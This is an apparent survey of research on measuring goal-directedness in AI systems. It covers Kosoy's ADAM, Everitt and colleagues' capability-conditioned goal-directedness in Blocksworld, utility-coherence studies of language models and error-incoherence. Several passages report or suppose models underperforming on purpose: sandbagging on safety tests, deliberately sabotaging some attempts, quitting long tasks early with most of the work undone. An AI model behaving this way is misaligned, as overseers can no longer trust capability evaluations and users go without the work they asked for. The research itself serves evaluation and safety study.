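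As written, however, the penalty still allows a mouse to be almost certain of something contrived. A prior that gives the default a weight of 1% incurs a penalty of at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, however elaborate the beliefs that make up the other 99%. An observer could take any complicated policy, attribute to it a 99% belief that departing from the policy leads to disaster, and give it a high score. Kosoy's later version of the measure avoids this by penalising the full length of the prior.

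### A version without limits on computation

Kosoy soon realised that she could define the measure without counting time or memory if the default prior was the Solomonoff prior. No program can compute that prior exactly, so a program can no longer always carry out the instruction "the optimal policy for *U* and ζ", and the limit on the policy's description length disappears.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, revised this version and named it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM):

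*g*(π) = max [min *K*(π′) − *K*(*U*, *M*)].

The minimum is over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, and the maximum is over all computable utility functions *U* and all universal machines *M*. A universal machine is in effect a programming language. Each one defines its own Solomonoff prior, because a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. Here that prior serves as the system's beliefs. *K*(*U*, *M*) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal and the machine together. To make a contrived hypothesis likely, the observer has to build it into the machine, and every bit needed to do so counts toward *K*(*U*, *M*).

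Kosoy lists some properties of the score that are easy to prove. The score is infinite for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which starts with the Solomonoff prior and always maximises expected utility. A computable policy can score at most about *K*(π), so the score could be read as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can still have arbitrarily high scores. Changing the language used to measure *K* changes every score by at most a constant.

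In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that some very effective planners may score low. A program that plans by brute force can be short, and adding a few symbols can let it search for an extremely long time. It may then pursue its goal far better, but its score can hardly rise because its description is barely longer. Kosoy replied that she knew of this problem and regarded the version with unlimited computation as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation, as her first version did.

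A variant of ADAM replaces the shortest policy's length, min *K*(π′), with log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the chance that a randomly generated program does at least as well as π. If one random program in 1,024 would do as well, that term is 10 bits. The variant's score for a policy exceeds ADAM's by at most a constant, but Kosoy doesn't know whether the two scores always agree to within a constant.

### Comparison with universal intelligence

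Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already used description length to define the intelligence of any machine. They average a policy's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) *V*(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment and *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in it. AIXI has the highest possible score.

Kosoy objects that this score depends too much on the choice of programming language. Suppose a mouse always turns left, one environment gives a reward of 1 for turning left, and another gives 1 for turning right. Only the first environment adds to the mouse's score. If the programs for the two environments take 3 and 20 bits respectively, it adds 2^−3 = 0.125. In a language where the lengths are swapped, it adds 2^−20, or about 0.000001, which is smaller by a factor of about 131,000.

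ADAM subtracts description lengths instead of using them as exponents, so a change of language can only add or remove a fixed number of bits. This makes little difference to a score in the thousands, but it could exceed a thermostat's entire score. For Legg and Hutter's measure, the choice of language can even determine what counts as ideal behaviour. In some languages, AIXI repeats the same action forever because, under its prior, any other action probably leads to a bad state it can never leave.

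The two measures also treat goals differently. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can simply tell an arbitrary machine what it is supposed to do, just as researchers give animals food in intelligence tests. A system that observed these rewards but ignored them and skilfully pursued its own goal would get a low score for universal intelligence, even though this is the kind of system that worries safety researchers. ADAM searches over all computable utility functions, so it could give such a system a high score.

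### Can an observer recover the goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows any planner, including one that minimises reward. Kosoy rules out such planners by assuming that a system with a goal tries to achieve it. Suppose a Go program wins every game, and an observer proposes that its goal is to lose. The program never loses, so even the policies with the shortest descriptions do at least as well at losing, and the proposed goal scores about zero. Kosoy's measure therefore distinguishes a goal from its opposite, but only because of this assumption about planners.

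Alongside her first definition, Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, and presented this as the opposite of Armstrong's view. According to the conjecture, if a policy scores very highly for one combination of utility function and prior, and as highly for another, then the best policy for the second must be almost the best for the first.

A critic objected that two different utility functions could still have the same optimal policy, so an observer couldn't tell which was the true one. Kosoy answered that the aim was to find behaviour that serves the utility function, not necessarily to identify it. An observer with more computing power might watch a system that does as well as its own limited computing power allows, and want to do better on its behalf. She also thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, although another version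 might work.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a different conjecture for when the prior is known. It is that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two utility functions, then around any possible history each function is a rescaled version of the other. Readers soon found counterexamples. Kosoy herself gave the simplest one after a reader's question. It changes the utility of everything after an action the policy never takes. If a mouse never enters the right-hand wing of a house, for example, its behaviour doesn't show exactly how bad it thinks that wing is.

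Another counterexample uses two utility functions that both reward an unbroken run of the same action. Always taking that action is optimal for both under reasonable assumptions, but the functions are not rescaled versions of each other. A policy this simple scores close to zero on ADAM, so the counterexample doesn't rule out a similar result for policies with very high scores. The reader who found it suspected that those policies would have the same problem, but had no example.

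Kosoy wants to use these ideas to build an AI that infers a person's goals from their policy and pursues those goals better than the person can. She points out that the inference would presumably be perfect only as the score approaches infinity, when the person is already acting optimally and needs no help. For anyone with a finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

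Several other questions about ADAM are open:

- Can chance produce a goal-directed policy? Coin tosses easily produce a complicated policy, but Kosoy conjectures that the average score of a policy generated by any random procedure is at most about the description length of the procedure.
- How closely spaced are the possible scores? Kosoy asks for a slowly growing function *f* such that, for every *n*, some policy scores between *n* and *f*(*n*).
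- How high can a system with limited memory score? If it has *n* internal states, its description length, and hence its score, grows no faster than *n* log *n*. Nobody knows whether any such system comes close to this limit.

### Computing the score

No program can compute ADAM exactly, because it requires comparing policies by their expected utilities under the Solomonoff prior and measuring description length, neither of which is computable. A reader tried to tighten the limit for systems with few internal states by testing all such systems and copying the best. Kosoy replied that no program could carry out the test.

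Even with rough estimates, it is easier to rule out a high score than to establish one. If an observer finds a short policy that plays as well as a Go program, the goal of winning at Go can't justify a high score for that program. To establish a high score, the observer would have to show that no short policy plays as well, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

Counting computation makes the problem finite for a finite set of goals, environments and policies, but the number of policies still grows exponentially with their length. Kosoy has asked how hard her first measure is to compute, given either a description of the policy or the ability to query it. She has since praised Ali Cataltepe's work on time complexity in string machines as an elegant way to include running time in the theory, but that work is not a method for scoring real systems.

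Xu and Rivera describe their comparison of random rewards with random policies as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's measure. The simplification removes most of what is distinctive about her measure, because they sample policies without favouring simple ones. They mention that rewards could be drawn from a distribution that favours simple rewards, as in Kosoy's measure, but they used sparse rewards in their experiments instead.

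The ideal definition samples uniformly from all the optimal policies for a reward, which is impossible if they can't all be listed. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* also relaxes this requirement in realistic environments so that the score can be computed, and acknowledges that the sampling is then no longer uniform. If a training algorithm supplies the policies, it may produce some optimal policies more often than others for reasons unrelated to goals, and a classifier may learn to recognise patterns specific to that algorithm.

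## Separating effort from ability

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be trying. MEG gives the same score to two mice that each find the cheese eight times in ten, although one has a poor sense of smell and always follows it, while the other has a perfect sense of smell and often ignores it. The difference matters for safety because the second mouse could suddenly do much better without learning anything new.

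In *Focus* (2020), Adam Shimi argues that a system can pursue a goal even if it is bad at achieving it. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would still be trying to win. Shimi proposes measuring how hard a system tries by its *focus*. The observer defines a reward of 1 for states that achieve the goal and 0 for all others, then collects every policy that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including weak ones from early in training. The closer the system's policy is to one of these, the higher its focus, so a weak player can have as much focus as a strong one.

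The difficulty is deciding how much training a policy needs before it counts. If it needs none, any starting policy qualifies and every system has maximum focus. Shimi suggested that training should update the value of every state at least once. A reader objected that a Go program that had visited every state would be extremely capable, and Shimi dropped the condition without finding a replacement. Another reader suggested modelling agents as planners, where ability is how well they search and effort is how much they search. A good searcher that stops early can reach the same answer as a poor one that keeps going, so the answer alone doesn't show how much effort either made.

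### Performance as a share of ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, solves this by estimating ability separately. It defines *capability-conditioned goal-directedness* (GD) as

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*\*] − E[*R*₀]).

Here *R* is the total reward the system gets, *R*₀ is what it would get by acting at random, and *R*\* is the most that any policy with the same abilities could be expected to get.

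Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give towers averaging 13 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is (16 − 13)/(18 − 13) = 0.6.

The two mice now get different scores. A mouse moving at random finds the cheese half the time. The mouse with the poor nose can find it at most 80% of the time, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The mouse with the perfect nose could find it every time, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is the share of runs on which it follows its nose.

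A negative GD means the system does worse than random. A GD above 1 means the observer has underestimated the system's ability. If the observer thought the tower-builder could reach only 15.5 cm, its GD would be 1.2.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory avoid some of the odd cases they raised against MEG, such as the stone that craves cheese, because it takes the system's limits into account. But for a stone, random behaviour, full effort and actual performance all give the same result, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined score seems reasonable here, since the stone's behaviour is no evidence of what it wants. Systems with only a little ability are more of a problem in practice. If a model using its full abilities would build towers only 0.5 cm taller than random ones, an error of 0.1 cm in the average height of its towers changes its GD by 0.2.

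### Testing each ability alone

Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that break down into subtasks so that they could separately test the ability needed for each one. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The language model writes an action, such as measuring or stacking a block, and the program returns the result. Measurements have random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt includes this information and explicit permission to measure any number of times.

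In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The calculation of GD has four steps:

1. **Test the ability alone.** The model's only task is to estimate the height of one block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm and answered 9.26 cm.
2. **Record the error.** The true height was 9.46 cm, so the error was −0.20 cm.
3. **Simulate full use of the ability.** The simulation takes the blocks from a real tower-building run, adds a randomly chosen error to each height and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the true heights are 9.4, 8.6 and 8.1 cm and the errors are −0.2, −0.5 and +0.3 cm, the estimates are 9.2, 8.1 and 8.4 cm. The simulated model stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.5 cm, although 18.0 cm was possible.
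4. **Compare.** The average over 10,000 simulations estimates what the model could achieve with its measuring ability. Towers made from two random blocks provide the baseline, and the model's own towers provide its actual performance.

The other three tasks work in the same way but need more abilities.

| Task | What the model has to do | Relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
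| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose a division and build it | The same, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Choose a division and build it, with the heights unknown | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one. Each reply from the program also has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

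### What the models did

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used three, four and five blocks and ran every task and subtask with 30 random seeds. They excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

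Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then went ahead with a poor arrangement.

A model can take fewer measurements without making less effort. If it is looking for the two tallest blocks, it doesn't need precise heights for the obviously short ones. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured two blocks four times each and the other two only once, and built the best possible tower. Taking fewer measurements doesn't in itself lower GD, which depends on the finished tower rather than the number of measurements.

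GD also differed from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built towers as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD reflects something about the model and not only the task. Everitt and colleagues compared this ranking with a falling-tower test, in which a model stacks 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. The results matched the GD ranking except for the three Gemini models, so the agreement covers only five of the eight models.

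Changing the prompt had a moderate effect. On the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt urged it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt told it its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed below the level its measuring ability would have allowed.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested ten such prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prompts that described a task as futile or meaningless reliably reduced the effort and quality of the answers, as rated by another language model. Promises of money, threats of punishment and other attempts to motivate the models had mixed effects. However, the futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less, so a model that did less may have been following that instruction.

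### Whether the subtasks reveal full ability

GD assumes that small subtasks need less motivation than large tasks. If a model makes equally little effort on both, the subtasks understate its ability and its GD is too high. Suppose a model could build 18 cm towers but measures so carelessly, even when measuring is its only task, that the simulation predicts 16 cm. If its real towers also average 16 cm, its GD is 1 instead of 0.6.

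Everitt and colleagues consider their results evidence for the assumption. They argue that if it were false, either the models would have seemed fully goal-directed or the length of the conversation would have explained the shortfall. The results show that models do better on the subtasks than in the larger tasks, but not that they do as well as they can. In the run above, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings, though twelve would have halved its typical error. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings in this subtask as another measure of goal-directedness, so their test of ability partly measures effort.

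They acknowledge that the opposite is also possible, since a model might find a larger task more motivating or use the extra time to notice its mistakes.

### Whether the model can combine the steps

A model may be good at every subtask and still be unable to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

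The researchers also checked whether the models did worse because the conversation was longer. They asked the Gemini models for the height of each block in turn, all in one conversation, and then asked for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. The length of the conversation therefore did not fully explain the worse results. But taking a model through the steps also saves it from deciding what to do next, so the improvement could mean that the models lacked effort or that they were bad at coordinating the steps.

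Poor coordination is a serious alternative explanation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, concludes that agents that get most of the steps right often still fail the task. The GD simulation includes the errors a model makes within each subtask but assumes the model never loses track of its results or its place in the plan.

Another way to separate effort from ability is to automate part of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to request information from each other, send it when asked, and submit their finished tasks. When the researchers automated the sending, several models that had done badly became nearly optimal, so they could clearly make requests and submit work. Automating the requests didn't help these models, because they still had to send the information themselves and often didn't. They lost nothing by sending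 it, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. A small bonus for sharing helped models that often failed to send information, and explicit instructions helped those that lacked competence.

### Whether brevity looks like laziness

Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people and animals balance their explicit goals against background goals such as saving energy. They argue that it is still useful to know how strongly a model pursues the goal it was given. On this view, a model with low GD may still be pursuing another goal, such as brevity, very effectively.

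Training can change how long a model persists. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained with different limits on the length of a run. Agents trained with the shortest limit gave up too early. Those trained with the longest sometimes produced a working solution, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the solution while trying to fix it. Persisting for longer therefore doesn't always mean that an agent is pursuing its goal more effectively.

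### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all eight that Everitt and colleagues tested, and the best of the eight had little room to improve. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the experiments, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and above 70% for GPT-4. According to the post, a test with so little room for improvement can't show whether later models are more goal-directed, and the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, where performance on the whole task can be calculated from performance on the subtasks.

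Nobody seems to have published a replication with models from 2026, but several newer experiments address the same confound. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept each step easy so that a failure would more likely reflect a lack of persistence than a lack of skill. Agents had to find a set number of matching items in a collection of software files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, solved many tasks that required 50 items but only three of the nine that required 100.

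Cai and colleagues then tried two remedies on simpler agents. Preventing an agent from stopping early did not make it reliable on large targets. Combining this with a record of what the agent had already searched and submitted raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 31% to 69% in one agent framework and from 17% to 78% in another. In a related set of small editing and checking tasks, agents that couldn't stop early still completed none, while those with a record of the remaining work completed 25% to 50%. If the agents had only been giving up, forcing them to continue should have helped much more. Many had apparently lost track of their progress, which is a lack of ability even though it looks like a lack of persistence.

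In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) found behaviour that looks more like giving up. They gave five models simulated business tasks of increasing length, with a limit on the number of tool calls. On the shortest tasks, 2.4% of failed final answers came from agents that had done less than a quarter of the work and had more than half of their tool calls left. On the longest tasks, 54% did. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to produce 81 pages but submitted its answer after completing 11, using 172 of its 1,715 tool calls. The program prompted it to confirm, and it submitted the answer again.

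The software around a model can greatly affect these results. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 18% to 84% when Liu and colleagues ran it in Codex, which gave it more direct access to the tools and managed long conversations differently. An observer who saw only the original set-up would have greatly underestimated what the model could do. This comparison doesn't show that Codex would prevent early stopping, because in the finance tasks the model had usually completed most of the work before failing.

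Experiments in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) suggest that the number of repeated measurements is a poor sign of effort. Agents searched for the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory, using up to 60 noisy measurements. On artificial data, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. Simple scripted strategies used only 23% to 38% of theirs on repeats and found better candidates.

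These three models re-tested candidates very often, but this is weak evidence of effort. They re-tested less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, so they had probably been repeating measurements because they didn't know what else to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little. It used only 14% of its measurements for re-testing and often chose a candidate that it had measured only once.

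A model's stated intentions may not be a better guide. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. The strength of their stated intention to explore did not correlate with two measures of how much they actually explored, and correlated only weakly with a third.

### Only the goal in the prompt

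Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly each model pursued the goal in its prompt. Suppose a model can measure blocks perfectly but always puts block *a* in its tower, whatever the block's height. It would get a low GD for building tall towers but a GD of 1 for using block *a*. An observer could discover this by changing the reward function in the formula, but would first have to suspect that the model's goal was to use block *a*. GD has no equivalent of MEG's search for an unknown goal. Similarly, a GD score for reaching the exit of a maze wouldn't reveal the attraction to useless keys that Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B.

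A high GD therefore doesn't rule out other goals, and a low one may be desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on not pursuing a goal by every available means. A model that refuses to commit fraud when fraud would make the most money would have a GD below 1 for making money.

*GDM paper* suggests using GD to check safety tests. An unexpectedly low GD score could mean that the testers haven't brought out the model's full abilities, or that the model is *sandbagging* (underperforming on purpose). This check would work only if the model did its best on the subtasks, because a model that deliberately failed them too could keep its GD high.

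## Whether a language model's choices are consistent

An observer can look for goals that nobody put in the prompt by offering a language model many pairs of outcomes and checking whether its choices fit a single ranking. If they do, a utility function can summarise the choices and may be a clue to what the model would pursue.

For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the preferences are *complete* and *transitive*. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them because *x* would need a higher utility than itself.

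Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers fit a *random utility model*. In the *Thurstonian* version, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

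where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 90% of the time, and a kayak over a cloud storage account 90% of the time. Average utilities of 2.56 for the horse, 1.28 for the kayak and 0 for the storage account, each with a variance of ½, give both percentages. If these utilities describe the model's preferences, it should also pick the horse over the storage account 99.5% of the time. The table compares a model that does so with one whose preferences form a cycle.

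| Choice | Consistent model | Best fit | Cyclic model | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Kayak over storage | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Horse over storage | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10% | 50% |

The observer fits the cyclic model best by giving all three outcomes the same utility. The average log score is then −0.69, the same as for tossing a coin, compared with −0.23 for the consistent model. Held-out choices show the cycle even more clearly. An observer who fits only the first two rows expects the cyclic model to choose the horse over the storage account 99.5% of the time, but it does so only 10% of the time.

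### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally ran each prompt ten times, and repeated it with the options swapped. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs of outcomes that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

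For larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately and cycles were rarer. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples, compared with a quarter for a model that chose at random in every pair. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as government policies and the lives of people from different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

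These results show that the answers follow an order, but that order may not reflect a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used forced choices between jokes and between people to sacrifice, as well as comparisons of the populations of American cities and of the half-lives of atoms. A model that knows the populations will rank the cities without cycles, but that doesn't show that it prefers large cities. Combining several orderings predicted the models' choices better than a single ordering did.

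Some of Mazeika and colleagues' other tests are more relevant to goals. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers also described 20 situations in which one state of affairs makes a good result more likely than another does. Larger models' utilities better fitted the pattern of valuing a state for what it leads to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

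They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities apply beyond "A" or "B" answers. However, no painting was at risk, so this still tests only stated preferences.

### Wording, order and forced choice

A model's answer can depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Consistent with this, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a fifty-fifty preference, also made the utilities fitted to the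 model's choices much better at predicting held-out choices.

The explanation is convincing for the car, where the order mattered only near the price at which the preference changed. It is harder to establish in general, because a model that didn't understand the question could also answer by position, and averaging its answers would make it look indifferent too.

Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. One of the most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* concerned how models value lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how models value these lives using two rating scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale with no neutral midpoint, but the scores were more uniform on a five-point scale that included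 one.

Mazeika and colleagues had themselves varied the language, punctuation, option labels and phrasing of the question, and had put the question after long records of software work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes in much the same way each time.

Making the consequences more explicit had a larger effect. The original prompt offered a choice of, say, saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from terminal illness, but didn't specify what would happen to the other group. A reader reran the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, adding to each option that the other group would die. The preferences between religions and between nationalities became much weaker. The study's first author argued in reply that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. But he agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that letting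 them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one-to-one.

The numerical exchange rates therefore seem much less reliable than the finding that choices are orderly within one format. A goal that guided behaviour across many situations should stay the same when the format changes.

### Whether models act on their preferences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general terms with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios.

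Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model does better work when the reward is an outcome with a higher fitted utility. They asked each of their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor would fund.

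| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Added appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class…" against "You are a skilled…" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

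This is good evidence that a consistent ranking needn't act as an incentive. The models did do worse work for harmful causes, so consequences may sometimes matter to them. Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because safety training had probably targeted them. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the low-ranked options involved saving lives, so a model with strong preferences might still have no reason to write a worse essay for them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

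In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, so that the choices had consequences. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising, than when it was creative. They also tended to choose tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which agrees with the trend in *Utility Engineering*.

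A model's choices can be hard to interpret even when they have consequences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had models choose between coin rewards and content they seemed to prefer. It acknowledges that in some conditions the models may simply have chosen the larger reward, without weighing it against the content.

Preferences also differ between one-off questions and games with other players. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), utilities estimated from models' answers to one-off questions gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than utilities estimated from the same models' moves in strategic games. Predictions based on the questions would therefore have overestimated how generously the models played.

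### Mistakes that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for consistency in models' mistakes. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

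Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

One version of the calculation represents each answer to a four-option multiple-choice question as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, so every wrong choice has an error of 2. Suppose A is correct, and a model chooses A on 40% of attempts and B on 60%. Its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and its variance is 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48.

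| Answers over many attempts (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The main results use a logarithmic version of this split, and the squared version showed similar patterns. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Other tasks included questions about science, general knowledge and safety-related attitudes such as a wish to survive.

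Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so length might not be the cause, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether it is. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by dividing the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. Difficulty can't explain this gap, since both halves contain the same questions, but an attempt may also take longer because it went wrong early.

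Larger Qwen3 models made mistakes that were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

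*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, points out that the measure ignores how large the errors are, so a model that almost never fails can have an error-incoherence close to 1. As the table shows, if a model always gives either the right answer or the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals the share of attempts it gets right. Better accuracy on a question therefore raises the score automatically, which may explain some of the rise with model size on the hardest questions. It can't explain the finding about longer reasoning, because accuracy was lower on the questions where models reasoned for longer.

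The post also objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In a reply, one of the researchers disputed this count but agreed that size doesn't consistently reduce incoherence. The team also accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing name, and one member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

A score at either end of the scale doesn't show whether a model is pursuing a goal. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time, and so will other models trained on the same false claim, even if none of them is pursuing a goal. At the other end, a model that deliberately sabotages one attempt in ten would get the same 0.90 as one that makes an accidental error just as often. The researcher who replied to the post argued that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve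 an outcome nobody intended, but that is true only if the model schemes on most attempts.

Variation is more informative when the question is directly about the suspected goal. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected. This is some evidence that it had no settled view, at least when asked.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent may pursue its goal consistently at first but lose it during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this *goal drift* in a simulated investment firm. They told a language-model agent either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profit. They then used emails and news articles to push it towards the other goal, without instructing it to switch.

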